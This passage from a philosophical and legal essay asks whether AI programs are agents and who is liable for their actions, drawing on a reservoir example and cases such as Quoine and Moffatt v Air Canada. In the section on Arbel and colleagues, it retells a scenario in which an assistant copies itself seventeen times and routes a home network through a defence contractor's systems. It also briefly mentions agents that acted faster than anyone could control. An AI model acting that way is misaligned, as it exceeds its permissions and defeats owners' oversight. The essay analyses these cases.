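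Timaite and Castelle agree with approaches like Latour's that agency isn't a property of an individual, but they think these approaches neglect power and accountability. In their view, people attribute agency to one another in social life, and in doing so they hold one another answerable, give praise or blame, grant rights and impose duties. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research. In all six, an agent has some control over its behaviour, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's definition includes any element of accountability.

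This criterion easily distinguishes a person from a hinge, because nobody asks a hinge to justify itself. It also gives a plausible result for the gate controller. The farmer who wants to know why his water counts for so little asks the council, so he doesn't treat the program as an agent, although other people might.

Timaite and Castelle also warn that companies benefit when the public regards AI systems as agents, because people can then blame the systems instead of the companies. The warning is reasonable, but it fits poorly with their theory. If being an agent means being treated as one, a company that persuaded everyone to blame its program would have made the program an agent. To say that the company had misled people, we need a standard for when a thing deserves to be treated as an agent, and that standard will probably depend on what the thing can do.

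### The organisation as the agent

In *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be an agent. Köhler quotes their three conditions for agency: states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to intervene when the two don't match.

One reason to think that an organisation can have views of its own is that it sometimes can't simply copy its members' views. Suppose three councillors agree to lower the maximum water level if, and only if, the dam is weak and the town can spare the water. They vote as follows:

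| | Is the dam weak? | Can the town spare the water? | Lower the level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second councillor | Yes | No | No |
| Third councillor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for lowering the level, and a majority also opposes lowering it. To be consistent, the council has to overrule one of these majorities. It might lower the level because it has accepted both reasons. That decision would be the council's, even though two of its three members oppose it.

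The organisation that runs the reservoir could include the program as well as the council and the engineers. The organisation's forecasts represent how things are, *w* and the maximum level specify how they should be, and the gate lets the organisation intervene. This gives a good answer to who chose schedule B. No councillor saw the schedule and the program had no influence on *w*, but the organisation set *w* and selected the schedule.

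A part of an agent need not be an agent itself. When a person catches a ball, she is the agent, and her eyes have no share of agency in the catch. But a clerk who works for a council is an agent. So knowing that an organisation is an agent doesn't tell us whether a program within it is also an agent, as the clerk is.

We could apply the three conditions to the program by itself. Köhler does this with AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, which represents the board, aims to win and makes moves that tend to achieve that aim. He concludes that it is an agent, and notes that the conditions are easy to satisfy. The gate controller satisfies them too, so it would be a small agent inside a larger one. But this is agency in the thin sense, and List requires more than these conditions for free will.

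Unlike an eye, a clerk can disagree with the organisation. If the council told a clerk to direct every flood towards the poorest streets, he could object that this was unfair, and he might change the council's mind. The gate controller, unlike the clerk or the soldier, could only carry out the instruction. A language-model agent could write the same objection, perhaps more eloquently, but the council would have to vary the case, as with the farms and the town, to find out whether the agent had contributed a judgement of its own.

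## Who answers for what the program does

The owners of the flooded houses would send their bills to the council even if the language-model agent had contributed a judgement of its own. Someone who takes part in an action is often not the one who answers for it. When a four-year-old throws a stone through a neighbour's window, her parents apologise and pay for the damage, even though she threw it.

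People also answer for things in different ways. A minister may explain an official's mistake to parliament without being to blame for it. An insurer pays for a crash without explaining it or accepting blame. A program that could not explain, accept blame or pay might still be an agent, as the four-year-old is, so the fact that nobody holds programs to account does not by itself show that they lack agency.

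### Standing as a position

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that large language models lack normative standing, the position of someone who can make commitments, be asked for reasons and be held to account. He takes the idea of normative standing from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means making a commitment that other people keep track of.

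Suppose an engineer tells the council that the dam is safe at the current water level. She is committed to whatever follows from this, for example that nobody needs to leave the houses below. A councillor can ask for her inspection report. If she has none, she wasn't entitled to the claim, and she may have to withdraw it or lose her job. Fenoglio holds that none of this applies to a language model that writes the same sentence. People decide whether the sentence is correct and bear the consequences of relying on it, and the sentence has no standing until somebody reads it.

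Fenoglio thinks a more capable model would be in the same position, for a reason that goes back to Wittgenstein. Suppose a machine prints the even numbers up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. That is a mistake if the rule was "add two", but not if it was "add two up to 1,000 and four after that". On this view, nothing inside the machine settles which rule is right. The people who use it to count in twos settle that by treating 1,004 as an error. He concludes that no fact about a system by itself gives it normative standing, so no test of its behaviour could detect any. Similarly, a woman who knows more law than any sitting judge isn't a judge until somebody appoints her.

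He therefore describes "agentic AI" as delegated human agency. People define the objectives, constraints and stopping conditions, and the system selects operations within them. He says the same about the Hugging Face incident, which he calls "unsupervised execution, not autonomy". The agents acted faster than anyone could control them, but people had set their objective and permissions, and people had to answer for the breach.

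This is a good argument that today's programs are not accountable, but it doesn't show that they are not agents. Fenoglio uses "agency" in a "normatively relevant" sense that already includes accountability. The fox that wants the chicken has no standing, but it still acts on a goal. So Fenoglio's stronger claims, including that language models have no goals, don't follow from their lack of standing. He could reply that wanting, in the full sense, requires giving and asking for reasons. But then foxes and toddlers don't want anything in the full sense, and programs might still want things the way foxes do.

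The comparison with a judge also suggests that capability matters more than Fenoglio allows. People appoint judges partly for their abilities. The council couldn't make the gate controller answerable by passing a resolution, because the controller couldn't respond to a question or a reprimand. So some abilities seem necessary for standing, even if they aren't enough. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position, and rules out only that a system could acquire one just by becoming more capable.

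### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued, in an article called *The responsibility gap*, that sometimes nobody can answer for what a program does. In his view, we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. The makers and operators of ordinary machines meet this condition. But a machine that learns while it runs changes the rules it follows, so its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does. In that case, Matthias argued, nobody is responsible, because the machine isn't responsible either.

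The original gate controller leaves no such gap, because the council and the engineers fixed everything except the forecast. Suppose instead that the self-correcting version has been re-estimating losses for three years. One night, many small corrections combine to make it open the gate fully, and the street floods. The engineers had tested it as well as anyone could and the council had taken good advice, so it is hard to say whom the residents should blame.

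Fenoglio would hold people responsible, since he regards delegation without adequate containment as a human design failure. But showing that the machine can't be responsible doesn't show that a person is. Lightning isn't responsible for burning down a barn, and often nobody else is either. Whether the containment was adequate depends on what the engineers could reasonably have done, and in this case they had done it. Denying machine agency therefore still leaves nobody responsible, and people may overlook this if they take the denial as proof that someone must have been careless.

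Calling the machine an agent doesn't close the gap either, as the example of the four-year-old shows. It is better to ask who took the risk. Someone who keeps a tiger can't predict when it will escape, but she knows that tigers sometimes do, and the law may make her pay for the harm however good the cage was. The council likewise knew that a learning controller might do something nobody expected. Residents can fairly ask why the council used one, and a legislature could require it to compensate them without proof of fault. Nobody may be to blame for what happened that night, as is true of many accidents that involve no machine.

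### Legal agency without moral agency

A rule can make the council pay regardless of what the program is. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) thinks that existing forms of responsibility will not cover every case, and asks whether a program could be a legal agent without being a moral one. For him, moral agency depends on inner motivation, above all on intention. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. It differs from legal personhood, which is only the capacity to have rights and duties. A newborn who inherits a house is a legal person because she can own it, but she lacks the legal agency to sell it.

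Fourie combines the contrast between legal and moral agency with two others, between individuals and collectives and between humans and non-humans. This produces eight kinds of agency:

| Kind of agency | Example | Fourie's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult who can act rightly or wrongly | Conventional |
| Individual, legal, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
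| Collective, legal, non-human | A company | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation that bears guilt for a war | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
| Collective, moral, non-human | A company with moral obligations | Contested |
| Individual, legal, non-human | An animal, or perhaps an AI system | Controversial |
| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system as a moral agent | Controversial |

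The law recognises companies as agents, although philosophers still disagree about whether they are moral agents. This is a useful precedent for giving programs legal agency, but it is weaker than it looks, because companies have traditionally made contracts through people, such as a director who signs a lease. A program with legal agency could make a contract without anybody signing it.

Fourie suggests that legal agency might suit a very capable system whose behaviour nobody can adequately attribute to a particular human decision. It would add to the responsibility of developers and owners without replacing it. He doesn't work out which duties the system would have or how anyone would enforce them. He also doesn't show that the law needs this addition, since the tiger rule already assigns the cost without tracing the harm to a particular decision.

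Machines already change people's rights without having legal agency. In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning explained that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money. The customer accepts by putting money in, and the owner needn't know that the customer exists.

### Whose state of mind counts

This explanation becomes harder to apply when a legal rule depends on what someone knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned 13 trades between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which lost access to outside prices. B2C2, a trading firm, had written its software to use a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether whenever the exchange had too few orders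 to calculate a better one. The usual price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

The exchange then automatically closed the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether, and bought ether from B2C2 at about 10 bitcoin per unit, roughly 250 times the market price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about. But nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening. The court decided that it had to look at the state of mind of the programmer, Maxime Boonen, from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone mistaken would ever accept the offer, and whether he had meant to exploit this. He had set the price so that the software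 could keep running when the exchange had few orders. The majority held that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. Four judges were in the majority, according to *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a barristers' summary from Fountain Court.

The court looked at the programmer because B2C2's program was deterministic and so couldn't develop responses of its own. This reasoning treats the program much like the clerk who looks up a fixed fine, and it would also apply to the gate controller.

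However, a program can give the same output every time without its programmer knowing what that output will be. A trading system that runs a neural network with fixed parameters may be deterministic even though nobody wrote a price of 10 bitcoin into it. Examining the programmer's mind would reveal very little about why the system made the offer. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers how the rules on mistake might apply to non-deterministic systems that run without human involvement. But for either kind of system, a court would need to know whether a person had settled the price in advance.

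In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a tax office letter stating a result that nobody had decided. Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and he asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a computer template and did not read the letter it generated before it went out. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January 2015 and described this sum as including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from a bank and paid the sum in full. More than a year later, the tax office cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

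All three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant the payment would clear the whole debt, but two of them held that the tax office had made no decision to cancel the interest. As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, for a decision, the majority required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had reached the conclusion it expressed.

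Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a human mental process, but thought this might soon be "an artefact of the past", because government departments already used programs to make decisions in bulk. At least one Australian statute expressly treated a computer program's decision as the agency's own. He would have asked whether the official was doing his normal job and whether outsiders would take the letter for a decision. Kerr argued that the tax office couldn't have disowned a wrongly typed letter that the official had dictated and then signed without checking. He also doubted the majority's view that cases like this one would be rare.

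Kerr attributed the decision to the tax office, so he didn't need to suppose that the template had a mind. The majority's approach shows that denying machine agency doesn't always protect the public. In the majority's view, neither the program nor any official had decided anything, and the taxpayer bore the cost of the mistake.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia reached the opposite result about who should pay. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled this out. When he claimed the money, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

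The tribunal took Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this a "remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot's answers were accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal was surely right that the airline should pay, but it could have reached this result without denying that the chatbot was an agent. If a check-in employee had carelessly given Moffatt the same advice, the airline would normally have been liable, even though the employee would certainly have been an agent. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, and it gives no test for whether a more capable system would count as an agent.

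### Later rulings and reform

An American case shows that the latitude people give a program can still matter in law. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a rejected job applicant claimed that Workday's hiring software discriminated against him. A federal judge in California let him argue that Workday itself had acted as the employers' agent, because according to his complaint the software recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of just applying the employers' criteria.

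California has since passed a law, in force from January 2026, that bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that it caused harm autonomously. They can still present evidence that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, so there may still be accidents for which nobody is liable.

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, warned of "liability gaps" in its 2025 discussion paper *AI and the Law*. In these gaps, no person or company is liable for harm that an AI system causes. The Commission raised legal personality for AI systems as one potentially radical answer, without recommending it. One danger is that developers could use such a legal person to avoid liability themselves.

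### A company run by programs

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a form of legal identity with human owners. Their starting point is that a court often has to know which AI caused a harm before it can hold anyone liable. This is difficult because an AI agent has no body, and it can copy itself, pass work to other companies' models and disappear. In their opening story, someone lets an assistant improve a slow home internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other systems. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network.

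They distinguish "thin" identification, which links an AI's action to a human who may then be liable, from "thick" identification, which picks out a lasting AI agent with coherent goals so that the law can influence it directly. They argue that both are necessary because a human often can't know what an AI is about to do. If a shop assistant murders someone, punishing only the shop would be absurd, since the assistant knew his own plans and could easily have stopped himself. The penalty must also reach the right agent. If Betty does wrong and her identical twin Anna is always punished for it, Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares about Anna.

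One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. Every legally valid action would require a digital certificate, which the owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could then grant narrower permissions to other AIs. Investigators could use the certificate to trace an action to the owner, which would solve the "thin" problem of identifying the human behind an AI.

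Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives and competition to address the thick problem. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager should share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly will waste their resources and close. The survivors should behave like single agents with stable goals, and the threat of losing their assets should make them careful.

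Suppose an A-corp operates the reservoir, and an illegal release of water would earn it 30,000 euros from selling electricity. If there is a one-in-five chance that a court will order it to pay 400,000 in damages, the expected cost is 80,000, so a manager that wants to preserve its resources should obey the law. But if the A-corp owns only 50,000 euros, it can pay no more than that. The expected payment falls to 10,000, and breaking the law is profitable unless the manager also cares about staying in business. A-corps would therefore need enough assets or insurance to deter them. Otherwise owners could move their riskiest work into companies with almost no assets. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. This helps with careless owners, but not with harm that no owner could have foreseen.

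They describe their argument as purely pragmatic and say it doesn't depend on AIs being conscious. This is clearly right for thin identification, which requires no wants. The law lets a company own a building whether or not the company itself, as distinct from its shareholders, wants one. Even the gate controller could have a certificate linking it to the council. Thick identification requires more, because a penalty can deter only a system that takes penalties into account. The gate controller's formula has no term for damages, so the controller would keep setting the gate as before until its A-corp ran out of money. An agent that works out what a lawsuit would cost and changes its plan has something that functions like a want, whether or not it feels anything.

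Other legal scholars think the law should focus on people. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin's view that the key question is how to allocate rights and duties "among *human beings*" when AI systems help or injure someone. Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime.

An A-corp might resemble the future institutions whose possibility Fenoglio leaves open, since it could lose a lawsuit and bear some of the consequences. But the kind of standing Fenoglio describes also requires taking part in a practice in which people challenge one another's reasons and reply. Having a bank account and a certificate doesn't automatically make a company part of that practice, and whether its AI manager could take part is the same question as before.

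### Tracking agency or allocating cost

Legal responsibility depends on agency more for some purposes than for others. A criminal court may acquit a sleepwalker of an act for which it would convict someone who was awake. The rule about mistakes in *Quoine* depended on knowledge, so the judges had to identify a person who might have had that knowledge. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal only had to decide whether the airline or its customer should bear the cost of the chatbot's wrong answer, and it could do so without a theory of what a chatbot is.

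Legal status is therefore poor evidence of agency. Maritime courts can hear a claim against a ship and order its sale to pay the ship's creditors, though nobody thinks the ship did anything. For centuries, English common law prevented most married women from making contracts in their own names, even though they were plainly agents. If a legislature made the gate controller a legal person, the controller would still set the gate as it does today.

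A program's abilities matter more when a court wants to prevent the next flood. A judge could have someone explain to a language-model agent why the last release was wrong, then check whether it behaved differently in similar cases. With the gate controller, she would have to order the council to change *w* or the maximum level.
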